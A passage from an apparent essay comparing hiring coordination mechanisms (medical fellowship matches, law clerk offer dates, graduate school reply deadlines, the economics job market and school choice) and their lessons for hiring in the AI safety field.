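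In November 2005 the four main professional societies adopted a weaker version. Their *Resolution Regarding Gastroenterology Fellowship Applicants* requires an applicant to resign the early post before submitting a rank-order list, so the applicant cannot keep it as a fallback. If Y had preferred Chi to Ana, Ana would have given up Z and then got nothing in the match. A cautious applicant might therefore stay with an early offer that the original proposal would have let them test against the match.

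The resolution partly made up for this. It declared early offers a violation and barred programs from withdrawing posts from the match after a set date to fill them outside it. Programs also had to give every applicant a copy of the resolution, so applicants knew they could back out. NRMP could punish programs and applicants who broke its rules. The release rule therefore probably helped, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the penalties and the societies' support.

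The new match first ran in June 2006. Niederle and Roth counted 121 of the 154 eligible programs in it, though the article from 2008 gives 112. The match filled 276 of 283 posts. In a new survey after the second match, only five of 58 participating programs said they had made offers before it, seven in all. In the same survey, 41% of programs rated interviews as better than before and 3% as worse. Some directors found that interviews had improved because neither side was waiting for an offer.

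Research fellows were harder to keep in the match. Programs that answered the survey wanted 19 fellows in basic science and hired 11. Niederle and colleagues found that four of the fellows hired early were researchers, some of whom had already worked in the laboratory that hired them. The match software lets programs turn an unfilled research post into a clinical one, which reduces the pressure to fill it early. Even so, Proctor and coauthors, quoted in *The gastro fellowship match after five years* (2011), said they knew of several research candidates who had received offers outside the match. In *update on gastroenterology match* (2016), Proctor estimated that less than 10% of offers were still made outside the match.

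The match is still in use and filled 755 of 759 posts at 254 programs for fellowships starting in 2026, according to *2026 gastroenterology fellowship match* (Becker's ASC).

### Would an AI safety match survive a shock?

The large surplus of applicants for AI safety fellowships should not threaten a match, since a steady imbalance did no harm in laboratory experiments or in medicine. A sudden change in the balance of applicants and positions might, and funding and demand in AI safety can both change within months.

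A loss of funding is probably the less dangerous kind, because it would add to the surplus of applicants, and programs with plenty of applicants have little reason to hurry to hire. It would cause difficulty if posts disappeared after applicants had ranked them. NRMP's *2026 MPA SMS Institution* (2025), the agreement for hospitals in its fellowship matches, sets a deadline for changing the number of posts and allows requests for exceptions in an extreme emergency, such as a loss of funding. Under the applicants' agreement, NRMP's *2026 MPA SMS Applicant* (2025), only NRMP can release either side from a completed match. An AI safety match would need similar powers, and it might have to use them more often, because a small nonprofit can depend on one or two grants.

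A hiring boom looks more dangerous. Suppose an AI company decides in April to hire 40 safety researchers and recruits many of the strongest fellowship applicants. The fellowship programs would soon notice who was missing, but the remaining applicants would still believe that programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and would take the first offer they got. Applications could still far outnumber posts. Gastroenterology programs likewise complained of too few *good* applicants even after the overall numbers had recovered. Organizers could publish application numbers while applications were open, but applicants would still not know how many strong competitors had left.

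It is also unclear who could release applicants from early acceptances. Gastroenterology had four societies that could speak for the specialty, but AI safety has no such professional body. Employers in a match could promise to release anyone who had accepted their offer before the match, and funders could require grantees to make that promise. Neither step would bind an AI company that didn't join the match.

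That may matter less than it seems, because most American employees are legally free to resign. Researchers stick to early acceptances mainly because they fear a bad reputation in a small field. If most employers publicly promised not to hold a withdrawal against anyone, that could remove much of the fear. But a release rule helps only applicants who would rather have a post in the match, so it doesn't help a nonprofit whose first choice is happy with a company job they have already accepted.

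After the gastroenterology match collapsed, the NRMP changed its rules. Since 2001 it has required a specialty's sponsor to commit at least 75% of eligible programs and 75% of positions each year. AI safety employers could similarly sign up on the condition that enough of their competitors do too, which would address the fear that Proctor's colleagues expressed. Someone would still have to decide which employers are eligible and persuade them to sign.

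Niederle and Roth observe that most markets with a clearinghouse had suffered severe and widely felt congestion or unraveling, and also had organizations strong enough to coordinate everyone. Hiring for orthopedic surgery fellowships had unraveled much as it had in gastroenterology, but reform was difficult because several subspecialties recruited similar fellows and no single society could bring them together. AI safety employers face congestion in applications, but there is no clear evidence that their hiring has unraveled, and they have even less central organization than the orthopedic surgeons did.

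## Agreed offer dates for law clerks and doctoral students

Gastroenterologists used rules about early offers to protect a match, but American federal judges and graduate schools have tried agreeing only on dates, without a match. The judges' agreements keep breaking down, while universities have kept a common reply date for funded doctoral students since the mid-1960s. A common date would require much less of AI safety employers than a clearinghouse, so it matters why it works for universities and not for judges.

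### The judges' hiring plans

A law clerk helps a judge with research and drafting, usually for a year after law school. Some law firms pay bonuses of $175,000 or more to new lawyers who have clerked for a federal judge. Each judge hires only a few clerks, and the most prestigious judges compete for top students from a small number of schools.

*Market Culture* (Niederle and Roth, 2009) describes how, before 2003, judges sometimes hired clerks at the start of their second year of law school, two years before the job began. A Harvard memo published by the legal news site Above the Law (2012) describes students applying even earlier, in the summer after their first year. In March 2002, a large majority of federal appeals judges voted to hire only students in their third and final year, and only after Labor Day 2003.

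The plan moved hiring later for its first four years. But a survey of students by Avery, Jolls, Posner and Roth, summarized by Niederle and Roth, found that many judges started before the official date and that more offers than before expired immediately. The largest group of students accepted an offer on the first day judges could make one. Many never had a second offer to compare it with.

Students almost never break a promise to a judge, even a spoken one. Niederle and Roth therefore predicted that a new offer date would not stop early hiring unless the customs around offers also changed.

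By spring 2013, Above the Law's *What's the Latest News in Law Clerk Hiring* (2013) referred to the "remnants" of the plan. The judges who oversaw OSCAR, the online application system for clerkships, had just moved the opening date for third-year applicants from August 19 to June 28, according to Above the Law's *Clerkship Hiring Is Getting Earlier and Earlier* (2013). They also let judges receive applications, interview candidates and make offers all from the same moment, and the plan ended soon afterward.

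Judges tried again with a pilot plan in 2018. Under OSCAR's *Federal Law Clerk Hiring Plan, 3rd and 4th Pilot Years* (2020), hiring starts only after a student's second year, beginning with students who entered law school in 2017. The plan is still running, and Lat (2026), in *Supreme Court Clerk Hiring Watch*, quotes the timetable for this year:

| From noon (Eastern time) on | Judges may |
|---|---|
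| Monday, June 8, 2026 | Accept applications and recommendations |
| Tuesday, June 9 | Contact applicants and schedule interviews |
| Wednesday, June 10 | Interview and make offers |

Previously, judges could start interviewing applicants as soon as they first contacted them. Lat, a legal journalist, wrote in January that this had led to a "mad scramble," and the organizers added a day between first contact and interviews as an experiment.

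Judges must now keep an offer open for at least 24 hours, down from 48 in 2020. A student who gets an offer on Wednesday may have to answer before interviewing with a preferred judge on Friday, so even a judge who follows every rule can make what amounts to an exploding offer. The hospitals' agreements of the 1940s also came to allow less time for answering offers.

### Which judges hire early

In April 2026 the Harvard Crimson reported that a growing number of judges were recruiting Harvard law students during their first year. Most judges still followed the plan, and those who did not were disproportionately conservative, according to the passage quoted in *Unraveling in law clerk recruitment, along political lines* (2026). One student believed that some classmates had arranged clerkships through the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, in their first autumn, before taking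 any exams. Above the Law's *Conservative Judges Hiring Clerks Before 1L Exams* (2026), a scathing commentary, repeats this claim. Harvard Law School's *OCS Judicial Clerkships* page told first-year students in January that most of them would start looking for clerkships in their second year, but mentioned "a few judges" as exceptions. None of these sources gives the number of judges who hire this early.

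A law review article had already described the political divide in 2020, although Above the Law calls it new. Politics also doesn't explain why earlier plans failed. TaxProf Blog's *Judges Jump the Gun Again* (2026) condemns the latest early hiring but adds that judges "of all stripes" have ignored hiring dates for years.

The judges themselves give a better explanation. For *Stacking the Deck* (2026), the law professors George, Yoon and Gulati interviewed 146 sitting federal judges. Above the Law quotes an appeals judge who said that the few conservative first-year students at Yale would be gone by January, so "You have to move early or it is going to be a problem." Judges who want clerks with a particular outlook from a particular school compete for very few people, and one early rival can take most of them.

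These judges also seem to lose less by hiring early. A judge who chooses by grades knows little about a student before the first exams, but one who chooses by legal philosophy can ask older students about a candidate. A Federalist Society member told the Crimson that judges do this. AI safety employers also rely on recommendations from people they know, so they too may lose little by hiring early.

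Judicial organizations cannot stop a judge from making an exploding offer, and a student who complains risks offending the people who could hire them. A judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., told the researchers that "the judges will cheat, no matter what you do."

Judges who comply have run into other problems. OSCAR, like ERAS in medicine, makes it easy to apply widely, and one judge complained that students know nothing about the judges they apply to. Judges who follow the plan also often hire for posts that start years later, and students take another clerkship while they wait. Some judges have come to expect that extra experience, which leaves fewer places for newcomers.

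### The April 15 resolution

Doctoral students in the United States usually receive an offer of funding along with a place. The Council of Graduate Schools' *April 15 Resolution* (2026) is an agreement among universities that students need not answer these funding offers before April 15. It covers fellowships, assistantships, traineeships and full tuition support for students starting in the fall, but not offers of admission alone.

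A student who accepts early can still change their mind. Before April 15 they don't have to tell the program, though the resolution encourages it as a courtesy. After April 15 they must withdraw in writing. Until fall 2020, students needed a formal release from the program they were leaving, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *April 15 Resolution* (2025). Each university should include the resolution, or a link to it, with every offer the resolution covers, so that students under pressure learn about these rights when they get the offer.

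More than 300 institutions were signatories in February 2025, including most of the best-known research universities. The council revised the wording in April 2026 and required all of them to sign again. The new version applies to offers for fall 2027 onward (Karnes, 2026, *New April 15 Resolution for Fall 2027 Admissions*). Some programs at signatory universities, such as business and medical schools, may still set their own dates.

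Enforcement is modest. The Council of Graduate Schools' *April 15 Resolution FAQ* says the council does not mediate disputes. If a department demands an early answer, a rival department can take the offer letter to its own graduate dean. That dean contacts the dean at the other university, who should then correct the department. Most violations don't require this process. *Navigating the April 15th Deadline*, a guide by the University of Utah's mathematics department, says they usually happen because a department doesn't know its university has signed the resolution.

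The deans play a role similar to the medical schools that withheld transcripts in 1945. A physics department may badly want a particular student, but the graduate dean oversees dozens of departments and has little reason to quarrel with another university over one of them. No comparable official oversees judges' hiring of clerks.

The common date does create work. Utah's mathematics department sends its first offers in late January or early February, and usually makes 2.5 to 3 offers for every student it wants. Few students reply before late March, because they have no reason to answer quickly. Then replies arrive in a rush and the department turns to its waiting list, sometimes less than a week before the deadline. The guide asks students to hold no more than two offers at a time, since keeping an offer they don't want delays someone else.

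A large department can live with this uncertainty. Suppose it wants ten students and makes 30 offers, each with a one-in-three chance of acceptance. If students decide independently, between seven and 13 will accept about 83% of the time. Now suppose a nonprofit wants one researcher and makes three offers with the same chance of acceptance:

| Number who accept | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
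| One | 44% |
| Two or three | 26% |

The nonprofit has a less than even chance of hiring exactly the number of people it wanted. If it makes one offer at a time instead, its second choice may accept another job before its first choice answers. Hospitals had the same problem because accreditation rules generally barred them from taking even one resident too many. Niederle and Roth give this as one reason open offers and a common date worked for graduate schools but not for hospitals.

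### When the money became uncertain

In early 2025, universities expected large cuts in federal research funding, and some withdrew offers. GBH's *UMass medical school suspends certain PhD admissions, citing funding uncertainty under Trump* (2025) reported that UMass Chan Medical School rescinded doctoral offers and promised the applicants priority in future years.

The Daily Northwestern's *Northwestern directs some graduate programs to cap class sizes, defer enrollments* (2025) reports that Northwestern officials told programs in late March to defer, within hours, the offers that students had not yet accepted. One program deferred almost half of its offers to 2026. A spokesperson denied that the university was reducing class sizes and said it wanted to avoid enrolling too many students because more had accepted than usual. The University of Oregon's chemistry department rescinded unaccepted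 offers for much the same reason, according to Physics Today's *Funding uncertainties muddle graduate admissions* (2025).

All three universities had signed the resolution. It rules out early deadlines, but neither the old text nor the new one mentions withdrawing an offer before the student has answered. Once universities began withdrawing offers, a student with two open offers in March risked losing one by waiting, and so had a reason to hurry even though nobody had set a short deadline. A Northwestern professor said that offers withdrawn elsewhere had led to "many very early acceptances," which filled places sooner and made the remaining offers more likely to be withdrawn.

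Departments also found it harder to predict how many students would accept. Physicists at the University of Illinois wanted 45 to 50 new students and cut their offers by about a third, but still got 78 acceptances. The University of Maryland's physics department began guaranteeing two years of support to the strongest applicants and less to others. It usually has about 45 places and ended up with 36 students.

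Admissions in 2026 look less chaotic, at least in physics and astronomy. *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions* (Mulvey and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey answered by 81 doctoral departments. More than half said that about as many students had accepted as they expected. But about a quarter had more acceptances than expected from American students, and a similar share had fewer from international students. The common date remains in use after two difficult years, though students now have reason to wonder whether an open offer will last until April 15.

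### An experiment on offer rules

Judges and universities differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference matters. Niederle and Roth therefore built small markets in a laboratory and changed only the rules on offers. They described this experiment to gastroenterologists who were worried about early offers.

Each market had five firms, with qualities from 1 to 5, and six applicants. A firm could hire one applicant, and both then earned points equal to the product of their qualities. If the best firm hired the best applicant, each earned 30 points, worth $3. Anyone left unmatched earned nothing.

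Nobody knew at first how good the applicants were. Each applicant received a random score from 1 to 10 in periods one, four and seven. In period seven, the experimenters ranked applicants by their total scores, giving the highest a quality of 6 and the lowest a quality of 1. Firms saw everyone's scores as they appeared, but applicants saw only their own. Firms could make offers in all nine periods, so they had three periods to hire after the final ranking. A firm that hired before period four chose an applicant after seeing one score instead of three.

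The experiment compared three sets of rules:

- Firms could make exploding offers, which an applicant had to accept or refuse at once, and an acceptance was final.
- Firms could make only open offers, which an applicant could hold until the last period.
- Firms could make exploding offers, but an applicant who had accepted one could leave for a better offer at a cost of one point.

Niederle and Roth ran six or seven sessions under each set of rules, with 20 markets per session. At first the timing was similar under all three. By the last five markets it had diverged sharply:

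| Last five markets | Exploding offers, binding acceptances | Open offers only | Exploding offers, freedom to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers made before the final ranking, per session | About 44 | About 12 | About 12 |
| Markets where the first lasting acceptance came after only one score | 71% | 0% | 30% |
| Markets where it came after the final ranking | 0% | 77% | 60% |
| Blocking pairs per market | 3 | About 1 | About 1 |
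| Total earnings, as a share of the maximum | 93% | 96% | 98% |

The last two rows leave out one session with freedom to withdraw, in which an applicant never accepted an offer. With that session included, the difference in total earnings between the first and third sets of rules is less certain (p = 0.07).

The second-worst firm shows why binding acceptances matter. If everyone waits, the four best applicants go, in order, to the firms that suit them, and this firm gets an applicant of quality 3. The average quality is 3.5, so the firm would do better on average with an applicant drawn at random, and better still with one who has a high first score. It therefore benefits from hiring early if the acceptance binds.

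If applicants can withdraw after accepting, a firm gains little by hiring early, because the applicants who turn out to be good leave. An early hire who turns out to be the best applicant earns 12 points by staying but 29 by moving to the best firm, even after losing one point for withdrawing. One who turns out to be the worst applicant stays, because no better firm will hire them.

Even when applicants could withdraw, at least 67% of firms made an exploding offer in each of the last five markets. But allowing withdrawal took away most of the benefit of making these offers early.

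Binding acceptances can also spread early hiring to firms that would prefer to wait. If a few applicants are too nervous to refuse an offer before they have a better one, weaker firms hire them early. Stronger firms then have to make early offers too, before the remaining good applicants are taken. Under the first set of rules, the two best firms made about 20% of their successful offers after the final ranking, compared with about 90% under the other two.

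The total loss was small, partly because even a random assignment would have produced 75% of the maximum earnings. The effects on individual firms and applicants were larger. Compared with open offers, exploding offers with binding acceptances reduced the best firm's earnings by 16% and raised the second-worst firm's by 45%. The best applicant's match was 10% worse, while a middling applicant gained. An employer that few people would choose therefore has a reason to resist reform.

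This experiment deliberately left out congestion. Firms that waited had time to make all the offers they needed, unlike hospitals in the 1940s. The experiment also let applicants withdraw with little penalty. If the penalty had outweighed what a better firm could offer, the freedom to withdraw would have been worthless. Law students appear to be in that position with judges, and young researchers in a small field may be too.

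### What would enforce a date in AI safety?

April 15 works partly because most doctoral programs start in the fall, and the resolution excludes programs that start at other times. AI safety fellowships start throughout the year, so one annual date would not suit them, but programs that begin in the same season could agree on a reply date. A shared date would not spread out their work tests, which are often due on the same weekend. Permanent jobs open at any time, so a minimum period to consider an offer, say two weeks, makes more sense for them. Unlike the judges' 24 hours, it would have to be long enough for candidates to finish other interviews.

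Some organizations are also too small for the graduate schools' approach. A program with 120 places can make extra offers and absorb a few unexpected acceptances, but a mentor with one place cannot. A funder could promise to pay for an unplanned second hire at a small nonprofit. That would help where the limit is money, but not where it is a senior researcher's time.

Reputation should restrain these employers more than it restrains judges. A federal judge has a job for life and many eager applicants, while a nonprofit depends on donors and on goodwill among researchers, who already publish detailed accounts of how fellowships treated them. Publishing a list of signatories and stating the reply date in every offer letter would make violations easy to spot and prevent those caused by ignorance of the rule. But applicants worry about their reputations too. Niederle and Roth doubted that young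 orthopedic surgeons could feel free to break promises to senior surgeons they would keep meeting. Clinical neuropsychologists rejected as repugnant a rule that would have let applicants back out of early acceptances.

Funders could do some of what graduate deans do. A foundation that supports 20 organizations has little stake in which of them hires a particular researcher, so it could require grantees to respect a common date and could itself hear complaints about those that don't. This would probably matter most for little-known nonprofits, which are the ones likely to gain from exploding offers. The foundation would need to respond to complaints with a phone call long before it threatened a grant, or applicants would hesitate to complain.

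Freedom to withdraw works even against AI companies that never sign and don't depend on grants. If a company presses a researcher to accept in March, the researcher can accept and still leave for a nonprofit in April. As with early acceptances before a match, researchers would use this freedom only if employers promised not to hold a withdrawal against them.

The same freedom to back out can hurt small employers. Losing one student out of ten is a nuisance for a department, but a nonprofit that loses its only new researcher may have to start its search again. The freedom therefore needs an end date, after which applicants are expected to keep their word. Signatories could agree not to recruit, after that date, anyone who has accepted another post, but this would be a no-poaching agreement and carry antitrust risk. Relying on applicants' promises is safer, even though some applicants will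 break them.

Employers would also have to honor their offers. A small nonprofit that loses a grant may be tempted to withdraw its open offers first, as universities did in 2025, and applicants who expect this will accept whatever offer they get early. Signatories could promise to honor every offer until the reply date, and make formal offers only when they have the money. The University of Iowa's physics department did something similar in 2025, telling applicants that they had a place but holding back employment offers until it knew what it could fund.

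## How economists hire one another without a match

Economists redesigned the residency match and helped restart the one in gastroenterology, but they hire one another without a clearinghouse. The American Economic Association (AEA) coordinates a yearly market for new economics PhDs with a job board, a calendar, preference signals and a late round for people still looking. Employers choose whom to interview and make their own offers. Because the employers include universities, companies and government agencies, and the jobs vary a good deal, this market resembles AI safety hiring more closely than medicine does.

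### One season a year

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| September to early December | Employers advertise, and candidates apply, mostly in November |
| Early December | The AEA sends candidates' signals to employers |
| December and January | First interviews, by video |
| January to March | "Flyouts," in which candidates visit employers and present their research |
| From early February | Many of the first offers |
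| March | The "scramble" for unfilled posts opens |

Employers advertise on the AEA's job board, Job Openings for Economists (JOE). Candidates apply through JOE or through EconJobMarket, a nonprofit platform that academic economists built. In *Can the Job Market for Economists be Improved?*, Iskhakov, Johnson and colleagues (2013) explain that EconJobMarket passes on applications and reference letters but does not try to change how employers and candidates find each other.

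Each candidate writes one main research paper, the "job market paper," and sends it to every employer, so each additional application takes little work and candidates send many. *My Job Market Advice* reports its writer's 141 applications. Tomás Larroucau said at a 2021 panel of market designers that he had applied to 150 places that year and that some classmates had applied to more than 250 (transcribed in Rospuskova and Rubtsova 2021, *Policy Table*). As in medicine, shared application systems have made it easier to apply but have not helped employers tell which candidates would accept an offer.

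### Two signals per candidate

Each candidate can signal interest to up to two employers. As with residency signals, the aim is to get an interview with an employer that likes the candidate but doubts they would come. The AEA forwards the signals privately and was due to send this year's on December 3, according to its *Signaling for Interviews in the Economics Job Market*.

Candidates who cannot send a signal sometimes prove their interest in wasteful ways. Caterina Calsamiglia, who chaired the panel, wanted to return to Barcelona after her doctorate but feared that applying only there would make her look unambitious. She applied widely so that she could turn down other offers, and thinks she "probably wasted a lot of people's time."

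Candidates can send only two signals, so an employer can infer little from not getting one. Someone who applies to 141 employers has to leave 139 without a signal, which gives those employers little reason to reject the candidate for not sending one. Unlike urology's 30 signals, though, two do nothing to discourage mass applications. Candidates also have to choose carefully, since a signal is probably wasted on a department that already assumes everyone wants to come, or on one that would never hire them.

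The best-known estimate of the effect comes from the AEA committee that proposed the system. Coles, Cawley and colleagues (2010), in *The Job Market for New Economists*, used surveys of candidates and found that a signal raised the chance of an interview from about 25% to about 32%. Candidates chose where to send their signals, so some of that difference may reflect a good fit the employer would have noticed anyway. The data come from the first few years of signaling, when most first interviews took place in person. The estimate is plausible but modest, and it doesn't show that signals lead to jobs or better matches. Larroucau said that students at top departments took signals seriously, but he didn't know whether universities looked at them.

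### What happened when interviews moved online

Before the pandemic, most first interviews took place at the AEA's annual meeting in early January. Employers and candidates were all in one city for a few days, which kept the market on a common schedule. Interviews then moved online, and the AEA's *ASSA 2026 Job Market Information* confirmed that they would stay online in 2026.

Employers can hold video interviews on any day. John Cawley and Sammy Gold analyzed five years of candidate surveys for CSWEP (2024), the newsletter of the AEA's committee on women in the profession, and concluded that separating interviews from the meeting had disrupted the market. In the same issue, Anne Burton advised candidates on how to negotiate now that offers were less coordinated.

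The AEA's own guidance shows the schedule slipping. For the 2022–23 season it asked employers not to interview before January 2, and took no position on the timing of offers. A year later, Rousseau (2023), in *AEA Guidance on the 2023-24 Economics Job Market Cycle*, accepted interviews from about December 1 and cited concern about a rise in exploding offers. Rousseau, the AEA's secretary-treasurer, made these recommendations on offers:

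- Employers should not require an answer before January 31.
- Candidates should get at least two weeks to decide, although offers made in March or later may be shorter.
- An employer under heavy pressure to move faster should still allow a week, and should warn candidates in advance where possible.

The AEA has issued new guidance for each season since, most recently for 2025–26, according to its *Committee on the Job Market*. The European market has similar rules. *Job markets, plural*, a set of slides for PhD students, gives this season's European interview dates as December 14 to 17 and says the timetable is fixed through 2028. No offer should have a deadline before February 1, and a deadline of less than seven days is unacceptable.

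Employers can ignore these recommendations. Europe's organizers try to reward cooperation. Employers can also advertise on the European market's own website if they support the common schedule and reject exploding offers, according to the European Economic Association's notice *EJME 2024/25*. The reward is small, since they can advertise elsewhere anyway.

It is unclear how well the rules work. Exploding offers were "super common" in the 2024–25 season, according to one set of advice notes for candidates. Departments in roughly the top 30 usually finish all their flyouts before choosing, according to the same notes, while lower-ranked ones may make offers as they go. That fits the laboratory experiment on offer rules, in which weaker firms gained the most from exploding offers.

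Signals give employers a self-interested reason to wait, because those who choose interviewees in November must do so without the signals. But this reason is weakest for the most prestigious departments, which already expect candidates to accept.

Law schools had a similar experience. They hired nearly all their new professors through a central meeting in Washington until it stopped during the pandemic. Kim Krawiec, a law professor, wrote in 2022 that some schools were now making exploding offers before others had begun to hire. Some schools had done this before, but the meeting had at least given everyone a basic schedule.

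Demand for economists also fell sharply in 2025. *Economics job market update* (2025) quotes the economist John List's figures, which show that JOE listings fell 20% in a year, full-time academic posts in the United States fell 33%, and federal government posts fell 71%. AEA (2025) surveyed departments about their hiring plans after cuts to research grants and other shocks. A shortage of jobs gives employers less reason to rush, but it also makes candidates more afraid to refuse an exploding offer. The AEA's signals continue this season, so the shock has not ended its coordination. Employers have little reason to abandon the signals as gastroenterologists abandoned their match, because they give up nothing by receiving them.

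### The scramble

By March, some employers have run out of candidates they want, and some candidates have been interviewed only by employers that hired someone else. AEA's *Economics Job Market "Scramble" for new PhDs* describes a website where the two groups can find each other. Employers can register posts they had already listed on JOE. Candidates cannot see which other candidates are looking. John Siegfried, one of Coles's coauthors, told the Richmond Fed that people would be less likely to take part if their peers could see that they hadn't found a job.

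Coles and colleagues reported survey evidence that the scramble led to some hires. Some of those people might have found the same jobs by writing to departments, so this does not show how many extra hires the scramble produced. But the scramble costs very little to run, and participants don't have to commit to anything.

The scramble also comes too late for some of the people it is meant to help. Larroucau knew classmates who had not found a job, and believed several universities would have been very happy to hire them. But those universities had already committed to other people, so they had no jobs left to list in the scramble.

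### Why market designers have no match of their own

Calsamiglia opened the 2021 panel by asking why economists recommend centralized matching to others but don't use it themselves. Several panelists first wanted to know whether the market had a problem. Alex Teytelboym of Oxford said it had about 1,000 candidates for 1,000 posts and seemed to work better than hiring in other disciplines. Laura Doval of Columbia said everyone had heard horror stories, but nobody had measured how common they were.

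The stories are about both bad matches and wasted effort. Andrew Johnston, a labor economist, had a friend who got no flyouts despite having an article in a top journal. Departments later told the friend's adviser they had assumed they could never hire the friend. Larroucau said some candidates had more than 50 flyouts, though each could take only one job.

A later experiment gives better evidence that departments overlook people. Qiu, Chen, Cohn and Roth (2024), in *Social Media and Job Market Success*, posted 519 job market papers on Twitter and had prominent economists share a random half of them. Candidates whose papers were shared got one more flyout on average. If departments had already found everyone they wanted to meet, sharing the papers should not have led to more flyouts. But it did not noticeably change how many candidates found work, since 92% of each group accepted a job.

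The panelists gave several reasons why a match would be hard to run:

Candidates bargain over salary, research money and teaching, and some of these terms are specific to one employer and one candidate. Utku Ünver of Boston College thought this mattered less for junior posts. David Delacretaz of Oxford suggested handling this by having departments finish their flyouts by a set date and tell each candidate what terms they would offer. Both sides would then submit rankings, and an algorithm would make the matches. This would work, but candidates would be less able to use one firm offer to improve another.

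Oxford often fills several posts in a year and wants a mixture of fields. It might rank three theorists above every macroeconomist and still not want to hire all three. In a match, it could enter a separate post for each field, but Teytelboym said that universities often change their minds about fields once they see who is available.

**Control of the post.** At some universities, a department whose offer is refused must return the post to a larger division, which may give it to another department. Such a department cannot promise to hire whomever an algorithm assigns from its list. Doval thought these rules also explain some exploding offers. Ünver replied that universities would adapt if they would otherwise be shut out of the market.

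Itai Ashlagi of Stanford pointed out that matches have succeeded where people have to be matched, as when children must go to school or hospitals need residents. Economics departments and job candidates have outside options, since a department can leave a post empty for a year and an economist can work for a bank.

The most prestigious universities already hire the economists they want, so they have little to gain from a centralized match. Camille Terrier of the University of Lausanne warned that if even the top 10% stayed out, a match among the rest would be unreliable, because many of the people it placed would leave for better offers.

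Couples did not come up, although they are an obvious complication. A university that wants to hire one partner can try to create a post for the other, whereas a clearinghouse can only fill existing posts.

Calsamiglia said that some of these objections also apply to markets where economists do recommend a match. Hospitals and schools also care about the mix of people they take, and a match has to simplify what they want. She compared economists to people who invent a vaccine and then decline to take it. The more serious obstacles seem to be that departments don't fully control their posts and that the strongest employers have little reason to join. Alexander Nesterov of the Higher School of Economics asked why a few enthusiastic departments hadn't tried a match among themselves. Nobody named a group that had, which suggests that even supporters expect little benefit from a small match.

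Johnston proposed a recommender system instead. Candidates and departments would submit rankings, and the organizers would run deferred acceptance. Each department's match would be its first recommendation. The organizers would then delete those pairs from the lists and run the algorithm again to produce a second recommendation, and so on, perhaps 30 times. With the three applicants and three hospitals used earlier to explain deferred acceptance, the results are:

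| | Own ranking | Order of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| X | Chi, Ben, Ana | Chi, Ben, Ana |
| Y | Ana, Chi, Ben | Ana, Chi, Ben |
| Z | Ana, Ben, Chi | Ben, Ana, Chi |

Only Z gets a different order. It likes Ana best, but she will probably go to Y, so if Z has time for only one interview, it should see Ben. Nobody has to accept the result, so Z can still interview Ana.

Doval objected that a wrong recommendation could harm the candidate. Suppose Y loses its funding after interviews. Ana would now gladly go to Z, but Z has not interviewed her because the system suggested she was out of reach. Candidates who foresee this might submit false rankings, which would make the recommendations worse. Nick Arnosti, then at Columbia, added that the existing process was simple for candidates because they could apply everywhere and accept every interview. He said a recommender would make them think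 more strategically. Dorothea Kübler of the WZB research center in Berlin disagreed that the existing process was simple, because many young economists she knew had been forced to answer exploding offers.

Delacretaz thought exploding offers were the biggest problem, and a recommender would not stop them. The match he proposed holding after flyouts would stop them if departments waited for it. Johnston doubted that departments would wait, because any of them could make an exploding offer just before the match. The gastroenterologists' rule on releasing applicants responded to the same danger, but it needed professional societies willing to impose it.

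### How AI safety hiring compares

| | Economics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Universities, companies, government | Universities, companies, government, many small nonprofits |
| Calendar | One cycle a year | Several fellowship cohorts a year, and permanent jobs at any time |
| Application | One research paper and set of references, widely reused | Mostly separate forms and work tests |
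| Signals | Two per candidate, sent on one date | No common system |
| Time to answer an offer | Two weeks recommended, and not before January 31 | Each employer decides |
| Late round | Scramble from March | No common round |
| Coordinator | AEA | No professional body |

The yearly cycle matters most. Universities plan around the academic year, so most of their jobs start at about the same time. But Burton notes that employers in related markets outside academic economics have always hired earlier. AI companies would have even less reason to follow a season designed for nonprofits.

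The end of a fellowship could be a small hiring season. Programs that finish within a few weeks of one another could send employers their fellows' papers and mentors' assessments on the same day. The fellows would then be available at the same time, even if jobs opened at different times. Like economists, each would have one substantial piece of work to show every employer, which might replace some of the separate work tests. Employers could still approach fellows earlier, and the companies that run their own fellowships probably would.

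Signals would need some changes to work for year-round hiring. If each researcher had two signals to use at any time, employers could still trust that signals were scarce. But a researcher who saw a good job in March would have to decide whether to save the signal for a better job that might appear in June. Someone would also have to keep a central count, or an applicant could signal ten employers and tell each that it was one of only two. Fellowship programs with similar deadlines could avoid the timing problem by all receiving their signals on the same day.

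A scramble would be the easiest part to copy. It would probably fill few fellowship places, because programs with thousands of applicants can usually replace anyone who withdraws. It might be more useful for permanent jobs. A nonprofit that had failed to find a specialist could search a private list of recent fellows who were still available, without asking them all for new applications.

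## School and university admissions and the gaming of ranked lists

Economists have persuaded school districts to use deferred acceptance. New York City adopted it in 2003 and Boston voted for it in 2005, partly so that families could rank schools honestly. Researchers have since studied whether people rank honestly when doing so cannot hurt them. The answer matters for AI safety hiring because a matching algorithm relies on the rankings that candidates and organizations submit.

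### The old Boston rule

Under Boston's old rule, families listed up to five schools, and the computer first assigned places using only first choices. If a school had too many first-choice applicants, it took them in order of priority, which depended mainly on whether a child had a sibling there or lived nearby, with a lottery to break ties. Those assignments were final. The computer then offered any remaining places to children who had listed the school second, and so on down the lists.

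Suppose two popular schools, Park and Hill, have one place each, and a third school has room for everyone. Three families want places:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gus's family prefers | Park | Hill | Third school |
| Hana's family prefers | Park | Hill | Third school |
| Ivo's family prefers | Hill | Park | Third school |
| Priority at Park | Gus | Hana | Ivo |
| Priority at Hill | Hana | Ivo | Gus |

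If all three families rank the schools honestly, Gus gets Park and Ivo gets Hill in the first round. Hana has priority over Ivo at Hill, but she goes to the third school because Hill is full before anyone looks at her second choice. If her parents had falsely put Hill first, she would have got in.

Under deferred acceptance, Hana gets Hill with an honest list. Park rejects her, she applies to Hill, and Hill drops Ivo, whom it had accepted only provisionally. Ivo then goes to the third school. There are still only two popular places, but who gets them no longer depends on how well parents guessed.

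Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues found in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006) that some Boston parents understood this well. One parents' group told members who put a popular school first to choose a "safe" second one. A school with more first-choice applicants than places always fills in the first round, so ranking it second wastes the second choice. The Lyndon elementary school had 50 places, and 151 families ranked it first while only 45 ranked it second. The district's own guide advised parents to consider less popular schools if they wanted a better chance of getting their "first choice."

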